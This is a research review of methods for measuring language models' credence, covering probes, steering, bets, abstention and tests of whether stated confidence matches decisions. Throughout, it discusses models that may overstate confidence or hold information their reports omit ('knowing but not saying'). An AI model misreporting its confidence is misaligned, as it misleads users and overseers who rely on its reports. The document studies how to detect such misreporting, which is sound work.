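A cosine near zero between two probes' directions is limited evidence that they read separate signals. If two activations always have the same value, a probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second are perpendicular but can have identical outputs. Miao and Ungar recognise this problem and ran a better test. They removed the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence, which left nothing that a linear probe could use to predict it. The accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its explained variance, so the signals for accuracy and stated confidence seem largely separate in this model.

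That separation doesn't show that the model represents its own accuracy. If a model's stated confidence barely tracks how often it is right, good predictors of the two must differ, whatever the model's credence is. The accuracy probe was also trained on outcomes, so its output can differ from the model's credence. Suppose a model fails most geometry problems but has a credence of 90% that it will solve each one. Its activations will represent that a problem is about geometry, so a probe trained on outcomes will learn to output a low number for geometry problems, even though nothing in the model connects geometry with failure.

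Steering (adding a direction to the activations while the model runs) gives causal evidence about only one of the two directions, the one for stated confidence. Adding that direction to Mistral 7B's activations raised its average stated confidence on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23%. Miao and Ungar found this direction by comparing activations for the same question under different instructions, some of which told the model to be very cautious. The direction may therefore represent an instruction about how confident to sound.

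Miao and Ungar also steered the model's stated confidence on each question towards the accuracy probe's output. This cut Mistral's expected calibration error on MATH from 0.35 to 0.03. The improvement would help people who rely on the model's confidence, but it doesn't require the model to have believed the better estimate. The researchers trained the probe on the model's past results and used it to adjust the confidence stated on further questions, so the steered model states the researchers' forecast.

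### The reversal when a model solves and rates together

The relation between the two directions also changed with the prompt. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar computed each direction as a difference between average activations, such as the average on questions with high stated confidence minus the average on questions with low stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the directions reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt also asked the model to solve the problem. They call this reversal the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the effort of solving a problem registers as confidence.

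The timing does not fit that explanation well. The joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and Miao and Ungar took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning that could contaminate its rating. The wording of the prompt, or some preparation for solving the problem, must have caused the reversal. The result still means that a credence probe fitted under one prompt may give misleading results under another. The similarity also depended on the method used to calculate it, with probe weights giving values below 0.04 and averages giving values up to 0.26.

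### Whether another model's activations would do as well

If a model has private knowledge of its own accuracy, its activations should predict its mistakes better than another model's activations do. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with instruction-tuned models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly, using either the target's own activations on that question or another model's.

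On the full sets of factual questions, using a model's own activations instead of the best other model's changed AUROC by between −0.014 and +0.021. One reason is that two models are right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a signal about one model's success also predicts the other's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. There, a model's own activations had a small advantage of up to 0.034 on factual questions, but none on MATH.

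Miao and Ungar also report their improvement in calibration on MATH, so their probe may mostly use information about the problem that any competent reader could get. The models may still have beliefs about their chances, since two models could each recognise a hard problem. But good prediction from a model's own activations is not evidence of such a belief if another model's activations predict just as well. The small advantage of a model's own activations on factual questions is better evidence of information that only the model has, perhaps about whether it retrieved the fact.

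### Detecting an error without using it

Goel and colleagues used linear probes to look for a different kind of hidden knowledge, namely whether one of the model's earlier answers had been changed. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and presented them as conversations in which the model appeared to have answered the earlier steps. In some versions they replaced one of those answers with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10. The best probes distinguished corrupted conversations from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.985 to 0.997 in four small models, one of which they tested both with and without extended reasoning.

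The same probes could not predict whether the error would lead to a wrong final answer, with an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.53. The models' own ratings didn't help either. Nearly all were at one end of the scale or the other, and the answers were wrong about equally often at both ends. Goel and colleagues describe this as knowing but not saying.

The training label makes this contrast less surprising. The probe learned only to separate corrupted conversations from clean ones. All corrupted conversations had the same label, so the probe was not trained to rank them by how much harm the error would do. A probe trained on final answers might have found a signal. The comparison is also less clear because the models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, so most corrupted conversations that did not count as failures caused by the error were ones the model would have got wrong anyway.

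The high detection score also needs careful interpretation, because a probe at layer 0 already reached an AUROC of about 0.91 in one model when Goel and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole prompt. Layer 0 holds only a fixed list of numbers for each token, before any layer has processed them, so much of the difference was visible in the text itself. The activations do seem to contain something more, since probes trained on four types of error detected the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91 in every case, even when the fifth was an off-by-one answer.

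In one remedy, Goel and colleagues had the model redo the previous step when the probe detected an error. The probe then detected errors in only 32% to 39% of the corrupted conversations, down from almost all of them, but accuracy did not improve correspondingly. They conclude that the probe may not be reading whatever causes the wrong answers, and claim only that information about the errors can be decoded from the activations. A model's activations may distinguish wrong steps from right ones even if the model does not have low credence in the wrong ones. To call the model's stated confidence in a wrong step dishonest, a researcher would need other evidence that the model treats the step as wrong.

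### Where the network computes stated confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, offer the best causal evidence so far. They tested whether a model works out its confidence while answering or only when asked for it. They showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own earlier answer, followed by a line break and a request to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The activations at the line break cannot depend on the request, because the request comes later.

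They intervened on these activations in several ways:

- Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, with the strongest effect at layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the last token before the rating worked best later, at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break did nothing.
- Replacing the answer's activations with averages reduced the stated confidence to the lowest rating. Restoring the original activations at the line break, at a single layer, recovered 24% of the loss. Restoring them at the next token recovered none.
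- Copying the line-break activations from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying from another high-confidence case had much less effect.
- With a shorter prompt, preventing the final token from drawing on the line break changed 21% of the ratings. Preventing it from drawing on the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control.

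Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model automatically evaluates its answer, stores the result just after the answer, and retrieves it when producing a rating. The pattern largely held in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a model that reasons before answering. But in Magistral, overwriting the activations at the line break had no effect, probably because the same information was spread through the reasoning.

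The stored result is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and the line-break activations explained a further 38%. Steering at the position from which the model begins its answer did not change the rating. A gap between stated confidence and token probability may therefore arise because the model used other information, rather than because it misreported its confidence.

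Gemma's ratings had an AUROC of 0.71. This seems to conflict with Miao and Ungar's finding that stated confidence is only weakly related to accuracy, but their models rated their chances before producing an answer, whereas Gemma rated an existing answer.

The stored quantity influences behaviour, as a credence must, but the behaviour in these experiments is the model's stated confidence. If training has taught the model to overclaim, it may store the inflated figure. A credence should also affect other choices, and Kumaran and others report in a separate paper that steering a model's confidence changes when it abstains.

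The stored value could also help catch one kind of misreporting. A researcher could place an instruction to sound certain after the answer. The activations at the line break would stay the same, because they cannot depend on later text, so any rise in stated confidence would have to come from the reporting stage. Kumaran and colleagues have not tested such instructions, and they list the effect of telling a model to respond "confidently" as a question for future work.

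### Checks on a probe

A probe should be compared with a baseline that uses only the text. In the program-writing study, prompt length alone predicted success better than chance, so the researchers also removed the part of each activation that length could predict. Activations add less when the baseline is stronger. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to a predictor based on the models' output raised the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.004 on one task and by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions. The first task depended on whether certain identifiers existed, and knowing only which identifier was involved gave an AUROC of 0.98 for one model. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports a setting where ten visible features of the answers did as well as probes.

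Another good control is to compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question, because the probe cannot then succeed by recognising hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a case where, once the baseline included question difficulty, activations from early in the reasoning added little to its predictions across questions but still separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

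The probe must also transfer to new data, including negated sentences, other subjects and other prompts. For a credence probe, the most informative new data are misconceptions that the model clearly holds, as shown by its answers and decisions. A probe that gives these a low score is tracking either the truth or what most people believe, rather than the model's credence.

The third check is a causal intervention: the researcher changes the activations along the probe's direction and tests whether the model's behaviour changes as it would if its credence had changed. The same change at a nearby position or in a random direction should have much less effect. This check is needed because successful decoding alone doesn't show that the network uses the information. Kumaran and colleagues could decode both confidence and correctness at the token after the line break, but steering there had no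 effect.

A probe could pass all three checks and still have the wrong scale, because it learns its scale from its training labels. Questions about chance might help with this problem too. A researcher could describe a bag with 17 red and 99 blue marbles and train the probe to output 0.85 for "the next marble is blue". The label would then be the credence the model presumably has, and it wouldn't depend on which marble is drawn. The probe would still have to transfer to questions of fact, where the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge rather than from odds given in the prompt.

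## Inferring credence from bets, abstentions and other choices

Researchers can also offer a model bets, or the option of not answering, and work out what credence would explain its choices. Measuring this choice-implied credence requires no access to token probabilities or activations, but it does require an assumption about what the model is trying to achieve.

### The odds at which a bet becomes worth taking

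Suppose a model answers that St. Louis hosted the 1904 Olympics, and a researcher offers it a bet on that answer. The model gains r dollars if the answer is right and loses 1 dollar if it is wrong. If its credence in the answer is c, its expected gain is:

c × r − (1 − c) × 1

This is positive when c × (r + 1) is greater than 1, so the bet is worth taking when:

c > 1 / (r + 1)

At even odds (r = 1) the threshold is 0.50. One choice shows only which side of a threshold the credence is on, but a series of bets can narrow it down:

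| Gain if right, for a loss of $1 if wrong | Threshold | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 0.50 | Accepts |
| $0.67 | 0.60 | Accepts |
| $0.43 | 0.70 | Accepts |
| $0.25 | 0.80 | Declines |
| $0.11 | 0.90 | Declines |

These choices imply a credence between 0.70 and 0.80, so a model that states 90% overstates its credence by 10 to 20 points. Another bet with a gain of 33 cents has a threshold of 0.75 and would halve the range. The researcher should offer each bet in a separate conversation. Because sampled replies vary, the researcher should also repeat each bet and look for the odds at which the model accepts half the time.

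The same reasoning applies to abstention. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a model scores 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering is worthwhile when c is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is the betting threshold with r = 1/λ. A penalty of 4 points gives a threshold of 0.80.

In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring degrees of belief through choices. He knew that simple money bets were inexact, because people value money unequally and may be eager or reluctant to bet. In the 1930s the mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price they would set for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, if an opponent could decide whether they bought or sold it. Prices that break the rules of probability expose the person to a Dutch book, a set of bets that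 loses money whatever happens. In 1954 Leonard Savage published a theory that derives credences from preferences.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applies de Finetti's test to stock forecasts by treating a model's stated probabilities as prices. On 100 combinations of stock and day, an opponent could have made an average profit of about 0.2 cents per dollar staked against GPT-OSS-120B, more than rounding could explain. This tests whether the model's forecasts are coherent, but it does not reveal a credence separate from them, because the model never chooses a bet.

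Early attempts to have models name their own betting odds went badly. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) asked GPT-4o for fair odds on its answers to questions about causation. With a short prompt, it offered even odds 81% of the time, which would imply a credence of 50%, yet it kept 96% of those answers when asked to reconsider. A fuller prompt that explained the bet reduced the share of even odds to 55%. Pawitan and Holmes suspected that the model misunderstood betting odds. But even when a model understands odds, naming them is only another way of stating its confidence, so its choice to accept or decline a bet is more useful evidence.

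### When caution looks like doubt

The betting threshold is correct only if a model gives equal weight to a dollar gained and a dollar lost. If it gives losses k times as much weight, it should accept a bet when c × r is greater than k × (1 − c). A model with a credence of 0.70 that counts losses double will accept only bets that pay a gain of at least 86 cents per dollar risked. A researcher who assumes equal weights will infer a credence of 1 / 1.86, or 0.54. If the model honestly states 70%, it will seem to overstate its confidence by 16 points.

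The opposite preference can hide an overclaim. If a model with a credence of 0.70 counts losses at half their value, it will accept a bet that gains only 21 cents, which seems to imply a credence of 0.82. It could then state 82% confidence and look honest.

Choices reveal a combination of belief and preference. *Subjective inference* (2025), a theoretical study of what an observer can learn from an agent's bets, assumes that the agent is risk-neutral and cautions that this assumption is restrictive. Even when everyone knows the true probabilities, market prices usually differ from them because of people's attitudes to risk and delay. Wilder argues more generally in *do llms have beliefs* that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour.

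A prompt can also change how cautious a model is without changing the question. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B the same mathematics problems with instructions that praised either caution or confident, concise answers. The model hedged in 13% to 17% of runs when the prompt praised caution and in 4% when it praised confidence. Each condition had only 24 runs, so these percentages represent three or four hedged answers compared with one. At the medium reasoning setting, accuracy was identical under both prompts. If the effect is real, a researcher who read the extra hedges as lower credence would probably be mistaken.

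Savage's theory suggests separating caution from doubt by comparing two bets with the same prize. A researcher could offer the model a choice between winning $1 if its answer is right and winning $1 if a ball drawn from a bag of 100 is red. Neither option can lose money, so the weight the model gives to losses doesn't matter. If the model prefers to bet on its answer when the bag has 69 red balls, but on drawing a red ball when there are 71, its credence in the answer is about 0.70. The method still assumes that the model prefers winning to not winning, and that it has no preference for known odds over unknown ones. People often prefer known odds, and a model trained on their writing might too.

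### Whether simulated stakes matter to a model

Herrmann and Levinstein question whether a model would care about winning a bet, and several experiments are relevant to that question. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet a fictional currency called LLMCoin. By its own account, the study did very little to convince the models that the currency mattered, and in a few runs they spent more than they had.

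Other experiments varied the incentives. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) measured how closely models' choices fit the maximisation of some utility function, using an index where 1 is a perfect fit. Removing the hypothetical payments from the prompt lowered the index for a GPT model's choices about risk by only 0.004. Multiplying the stakes by 10, 100 or 1,000 made a Qwen model's choices substantially less consistent. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), offering money to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model raised its self-rated motivation before a task from 81 to 85 but slightly lowered its performance, so its self-report was a poor guide to the incentive's effect.

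*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. The models ranked outcomes coherently in pairwise comparisons, but the quality of their essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations did not improve when a preferred outcome was at stake. Other cues in the prompt did change the quality, so the models were not already doing their best. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) tries to make the stakes more meaningful by telling a model that its winnings determine how many extra processor cores it will receive for future tasks.

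Bets might still work if the model follows an instruction to maximise its score, whether or not it cares about the score. Wang and colleagues tested this with ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, by raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100 points, a model should answer only if its credence is at least 99%. The models still answered almost every question, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

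Taken literally, these choices would imply that the models were nearly certain of everything. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5 nano stated an average confidence of 51%. When the penalty was 10 points or more, only 19% of its decisions matched the rule applied to its stated confidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's true credence may fit its decisions better than its stated confidence does. But a decision that stays the same at every penalty cannot set both an upper and a lower limit on a credence, so a habit of answering is a more plausible explanation. Researchers should check that a model's choices respond to the odds before inferring a credence from them.

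### Whether confidence controls abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) is the most detailed study of this question. It tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B in four phases on 1,000 four-option factual questions.

In phase 1 the models had to answer. Kumaran and colleagues recorded the probability of the chosen option and, in a separate prompt, asked each model to rate its confidence in that answer on a ten-step scale. They then rescaled the probabilities with the temperature that gave the best calibration on another 1,000 questions, and called the result "calibrated confidence".

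In phase 2, GPT-4o could abstain, and it did so on 56.6% of the questions. Its calibrated confidence from phase 1 helped to predict when it would abstain. Each additional 10 points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or any other predictor Kumaran and colleagues tested. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its calibrated confidence was 77%, which they describe as its implicit threshold.

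A model that maximised its expected score would have a threshold of 77% if a wrong answer lost about 3.3 times as many points as a right one gained. The prompt did not specify a penalty for wrong answers, but it advised that "It's better to be safe than sorry" and warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. The threshold may therefore reflect the instructions as much as any lasting preference in GPT-4o.

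The 77% is also on a scale that Kumaran and colleagues fitted to correct answers, so it is not a measurement of GPT-4o's credence. The best temperature for GPT-4o was 4.1, which turns a raw probability of 99.3% into 77% if only two options are in contention. A stated confidence of 90% would therefore be above the rescaled threshold of 77% but below the raw threshold of 99.3%. The rescaled score predicted abstention better than the raw one, which Kumaran and colleagues take as a sign that it is closer to the model's latent confidence. Another possible reason is that rescaling spreads out probabilities bunched near 1, which makes them easier to use in a regression.

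Phase 3 tested whether activations linked to confidence affect how often Gemma abstains. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's activations on questions where it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining with those on questions where it favoured one only slightly. They then steered Gemma by adding or subtracting the difference while it answered 500 other questions. Without steering, it abstained on 28.2% of them. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

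Kumaran and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how the steering worked. A shift of probability from the abstain option to the answers accounted for 67.1% of the effect, and a change in how a given level of confidence translated into abstention accounted for 26.2%. They conclude that steering mainly changed confidence and left the decision policy largely intact.

That conclusion partly follows from how they defined confidence. Gemma always gave its most probable reply, so it abstained exactly when the abstain option had a higher probability than every answer. A measure of how much probability moved away from that option will therefore predict abstention almost by definition. They also built the steering direction from the contrast between answering and abstaining, so that direction may represent a willingness to answer as well as a belief that the answer is right. The experiment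 shows that an internal state controls the choice, but not how much of that state is credence.

In phase 4 the models were told to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. Both the threshold and the calibrated confidence from phase 1 strongly affected GPT-4o's choices, but it did not apply the rule exactly. When its calibrated confidence was 80%, it already abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. A researcher who inferred credence from these choices would get 46% for answers that were right about 80% of the time. Gemma rarely abstained under the original wording, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain most often at the 100% threshold.

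Stated confidence also helped to predict abstention in all four models, in both phase 2 and phase 4, even after Kumaran and colleagues accounted for calibrated confidence. This matters for a test of honesty because it suggests that stated confidence reflects something that also affects what the model does. However, stated confidence was worse than calibrated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the two measures had a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4.

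Probes on Gemma's activations just before it answered explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in calibrated confidence. Much of the variance they explained in each score was independent of the other score, and adding one score to the activations did little to improve predictions of the other. Kumaran and colleagues infer that both scores are partial readouts of a richer internal state. If so, the two scores could differ without any misreporting. However, thousands of activations will usually contain more information than any single score, so this result doesn't show that the richer state is a unified credence.

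### Credence or readiness to commit

In a follow-up study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) proposes that stated confidence mainly conveys how ready a model is to stand by its answer. Models answered a question and rated their confidence before being told that they would choose whether to show the answer to a user. Across four models without extended reasoning and two sets of questions, the AUROC of the ten-step rating was typically 0.13 higher for predicting that choice than for predicting correctness. For calibrated token probabilities, the typical difference was only 0.02. When Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence shared with the token probabilities, the remainder still predicted the choice but was close to chance at predicting correctness.

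A model that firmly believes a misconception and reports it honestly would produce the same pattern, because it should both state high confidence in the misconception and choose to show it to the user.

Changing the stakes could distinguish the two explanations. If the penalty for a wrong answer rises, a model should commit to an answer less often, but its credence should stay the same. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, stated confidence did stay the same as penalties rose, but the models' decisions hardly changed either, so the result doesn't settle the question.

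### Bets that contradict stated beliefs

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) compared a model's beliefs with its bets on 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured each belief both by asking for a probability and by reading the token probabilities of "T" and "F". In a separate prompt, they gave the model $100 and the market's probability, and told it to bet so as to maximise a given utility function.

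If the model's credence is p and the market's probability is m, it should bet on "yes" when p is higher than m and on "no" when p is lower. If its utility is linear in money, it should stake all of its money. If its utility is logarithmic, it should stake a fraction (p − m) / (1 − m) on "yes" when p is higher. At a credence of 0.35 and a market probability of 0.25, that fraction is 0.10 / 0.75, so it should stake $13.33 of its $100.

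Each of the seven models bet on the side its measured belief favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often placed most of their bets on the wrong side. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were on average further from the optimum than placing no bet. Pal and colleagues checked that the models understood the task by having them bet on a fair coin at market probabilities of 25% and 75%. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash bet perfectly, so poor arithmetic does not explain their later failures.

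The betting prompt also weakens the comparison. It showed the market's probability and told the model to form a fresh estimate, so the belief behind the bet may have differed from the one measured earlier. A sensible model would move its estimate towards the market's probability without crossing it, which would change the size of its bet but not the side. But if its original belief was close to the market's, a small random change could reverse the side. The sample prompt that Pal and colleagues reproduce also includes a worked example of a bet on "yes", which might have made models more likely to bet that way. This could help explain why each model's choice of side was much the same under both utility functions, with a correlation of about 85% to 90%.

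In another test, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong, or asked them to reconsider, and recorded how often the models kept their answers. A model should be more likely to keep an answer it is more confident in. With confidence measured by token probabilities, the rank correlation between confidence and keeping the answer averaged 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Llama 3.1 8B on short factual questions, it was −0.89 with token probabilities but +0.64 with answer frequencies, so whether the model's choices looked consistent with its credence depended on how credence was measured.

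### Decisions to attempt a task

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found much better agreement between models' confidence and their choices. Models were offered a series of nine programming contracts, each paying $1 for correct code and charging $1 for incorrect code. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. All the models overestimated their chances, but their decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates.

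To test this, Barkan and colleagues found the estimate that best separated accepted from declined contracts at each level of accumulated profit. This threshold correctly classified nearly all the decisions. They then used the thresholds to calculate how each model valued money. If t is the threshold at a profit of w, and u is the model's utility function, a model at the threshold should be indifferent:

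t × u(w + 1) + (1 − t) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Suppose a model with no profit so far accepts contracts only when its estimate is above 80%. If no profit has a utility of 0 and a gain of $1 has a utility of 1, a loss of $1 must have a utility of −4. Every model tested seemed averse to risk in this way.

The models gave their estimate and then their decision in the same reply, so they could choose a decision to match the number they had just written. The prompt also told them to decline contracts unless they were confident of success. The agreement between estimates and decisions therefore shows that models can apply a rule to their own stated confidence, but it is weak evidence that the stated figure is their credence.

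The calculation also assumes that the stated figure is the credence. A risk-neutral model that stated 80% whenever its credence was 50% would produce the same 80% threshold. After several failures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half the contracts, although its average estimate of success fell much less. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to strong risk aversion, but the model's credence might have fallen further than its stated confidence. If so, the model was overstating its confidence, and its decisions reflected its credence better than its estimates did. Bets on coins or dice in the same conversation could show how much risk the model accepts when it knows the odds.

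### When an agent's actions do not fit its beliefs

Agents take many actions in a row, few of which are explicit bets. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a grid with walls to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They trained probes to estimate the model's beliefs about its position, the key and the door, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each state. The belief-action gap is the expected value the model loses by choosing its actual move instead of the best move given those beliefs.

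Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the agent is in cell A and a 20% chance that it is in cell B. Moving up is worth 1 in A and 0 in B, while moving left is worth 0 in A and 1 in B. The expected values are 0.8 for up and 0.2 for left, so an agent that moves left has a gap of 0.6.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning brought its actions closer to its beliefs. But the probes identified its exact position less often after reasoning (13%, down from 35%), and their estimates were more spread out. A more spread-out estimate tends to make the expected values of different moves more similar, which reduces the gap whichever move the model chooses.

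The inferred preferences are also uncertain. They predicted only 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Part of the gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of what the model values or believes.

Some of their other evidence does not depend on the inferred preferences. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and moved into the wall anyway. They also tracked which move the model favoured as it reasoned, and asked it separately about its surroundings. Of 682 changes in the favoured move, only 14 coincided with a change in whether any of its reports was correct. Adding a sentence that endorsed the model's second choice often made it the favourite, even when the original favourite had a probability above 95%. A researcher who inferred beliefs from these moves would record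 changes of belief for which the model's reports give little evidence.

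## Testing whether one belief explains a model's reports and choices

Researchers normally have to assume something about a model's preferences to infer its credence from its choices. Khurram Yamin and others avoid that assumption in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. For each case, they ask a model for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another. They then test whether any set of preferences could lead a roughly rational decision maker who believed the reported probabilities to make those decisions.

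### The sufficiency and monotonicity tests

Suppose a model reports a 40% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients. In separate conversations, it diagnoses the disease in 50 of them and rules it out in the other 50. If the reports reflect all the model's information about these patients' chances, heart disease should be about equally common in both groups. But if 30 of the diagnosed patients have it and only 10 of the others do, the model used information in its diagnoses that its reports didn't reflect. The reports would still be perfectly calibrated, since 40 of the 100 patients have the disease.

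The sufficiency test therefore requires that the action carry no further information about the outcome once one knows the report:

Pr(θ = 1 | p, a) = Pr(θ = 1 | p), for every action a

Here θ is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not, p is the reported probability, and a is the model's action.

The monotonicity test requires choices to shift in one direction as the report rises. If there are only two actions, a model that becomes more likely to diagnose the disease as its report rises from 30% to 60% should not become less likely to do so as the report rises from 60% to 80%. The researchers also let the models defer. The share of deferrals can reasonably rise and then fall, so the test needed a more general rule.

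They derive both tests from a broad definition of a near-rational decision maker, who chooses each action a with probability qₐ and sets these probabilities to maximise:

Σₐ qₐ [p × u(a, 1) + (1 − p) × u(a, 0)] − C(q)

Here u(a, 1) is the value of the action if the patient has the condition, and u(a, 0) is its value if not, so the expression in square brackets is the action's expected value. C is a convex function that allows for randomness or habit. With one choice of C, the decision maker draws its action from a softmax over the expected values. With another, it balances expected value against staying close to a default policy.

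The facts about a patient enter this formula only through p, so two patients with the same p have the same chance of each action, whatever u and C are. The action therefore does not help distinguish them, and the sufficiency test needs no assumption about the model's preferences. The test also works for a decision maker who is averse to losses or distorts probabilities, as in prospect theory. The only restriction is that u cannot depend on the individual patient. Otherwise a researcher could explain any behaviour by assuming that the model preferred that action for that patient.

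For the monotonicity test, let dₐ = u(a, 1) − u(a, 0), which is how much better the action is when the patient has the condition. Raising p favours actions with a high dₐ, so the average of dₐ over the model's choices must not fall:

Σₐ qₐ(p) dₐ ≤ Σₐ qₐ(p′) dₐ, whenever p < p′

The average must also rise strictly if the choice probabilities change. The researchers do not know the values of dₐ, so they search for any values that make the average rise from each group of reports to the next. In this invented example, dₐ is 1 for diagnosing, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for ruling out:

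| Reported probability | Diagnose | Defer | Rule out | Average dₐ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.25 |
| Middle | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.45 |
| High | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.75 |

The average rises throughout, so the model passes even though it defers most often in the middle group.

The researchers prove that a model passes both tests exactly when some near-rational decision maker who believed the reports could have produced the same data. But the tests are lenient because they allow this decision maker to have any preferences. Suppose a model always reports 100% minus its credence, so that it reports 30% when its credence is 70%. Its reports still determine its credences, so it passes the sufficiency test. It also passes the monotonicity test, because a researcher can explain its choices by supposing that it likes to diagnose healthy patients.

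### Results on four medical tasks

The researchers tested four models on the diagnosis of structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. Each task had 200 cases, and they queried each case five times. They measured how much information the decision carried about the outcome beyond the report, and this was above zero in all 16 combinations of model and task. To judge the size of the failures, they also trained one predictor of the outcome on the report alone and another on the report and the decision together:

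| Model | Sufficiency test failed | Average reduction in squared error from adding the decision | Strict monotonicity held |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4 of 4 tasks | 5% | 2 of 4 tasks |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 of 4 tasks | 5% | 3 of 4 tasks |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 4 of 4 tasks | 6% | 2 of 4 tasks |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4 of 4 tasks | 15% | 2 of 4 tasks |

The researchers conclude that the reports imperfectly summarize what the models use in their decisions, but that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. This conclusion is fair on average, though the discrepancies depend a good deal on the task. Adding the decision reduced the error by an average of 2% on fever and 16% on heart disease, with a 22% reduction for DeepSeek-R1 on heart disease. In half of the 16 combinations, the confidence interval for the reduction was not entirely above zero.

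Recalibrating the reports did not help, and the measured dependence rose in 15 of the 16 combinations. Recalibration gives every patient with the same report the same new number, so if a report of 40% fails to distinguish two groups of patients, changing it to 35% for all of them will not separate the groups.

Strict monotonicity held in 9 of the 16 combinations. In six others, including all four models on diabetes, the results were compatible with choices that never moved the wrong way but did not clearly move the right way at every step. The only clear violation was by Llama on fever. Llama's choices on infant crying moved the most steadily, yet its reports there left out the most information by the researchers' main measure. A model's choices can follow its reports closely while also responding to information the reports omit.

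A model can fail the sufficiency test without misreporting. When the researchers repeated the same request for a probability, the answers varied with a standard deviation of about 10 points. Suppose a model's underlying belief about a patient is about 40%, but in any one conversation it arrives at 30% or 50%. Its report is then one noisy reading of that belief, and its decision in another conversation reflects a second reading. Two readings give more information than one, so the decision will help predict the outcome even if the model honestly reports the probability it arrives at each time.

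The researchers also told the models that their score would depend on squared error. An agent that cares about such a score does best by reporting its actual belief. GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's reports changed by 7 to 11 points, about as much as they usually varied. Llama's changed by 22 points, more than twice its usual variation, so at least for Llama, the reported figure depended heavily on how the researchers asked for it.

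### One latent belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder assume that for each case a model has a single degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1. They treat every answer, including the stated probability, as a noisy sign of z. They cannot observe z directly, so they infer it from the model's answers to many differently worded requests. If this one number can also predict the model's answers to requests they did not use to infer it, they regard belief as a useful description of the model's behaviour.

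They used 500 cases in each of three domains. One was whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, and another was whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf. The third was which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher average response. For each case, nine models answered 16 prompts in separate conversations. Most of the prompts ask for decisions:

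| Type of prompt | Number | Example for kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical probability | 1 | Estimate the probability of disease |
| Five-way choice | 2 | Choose from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
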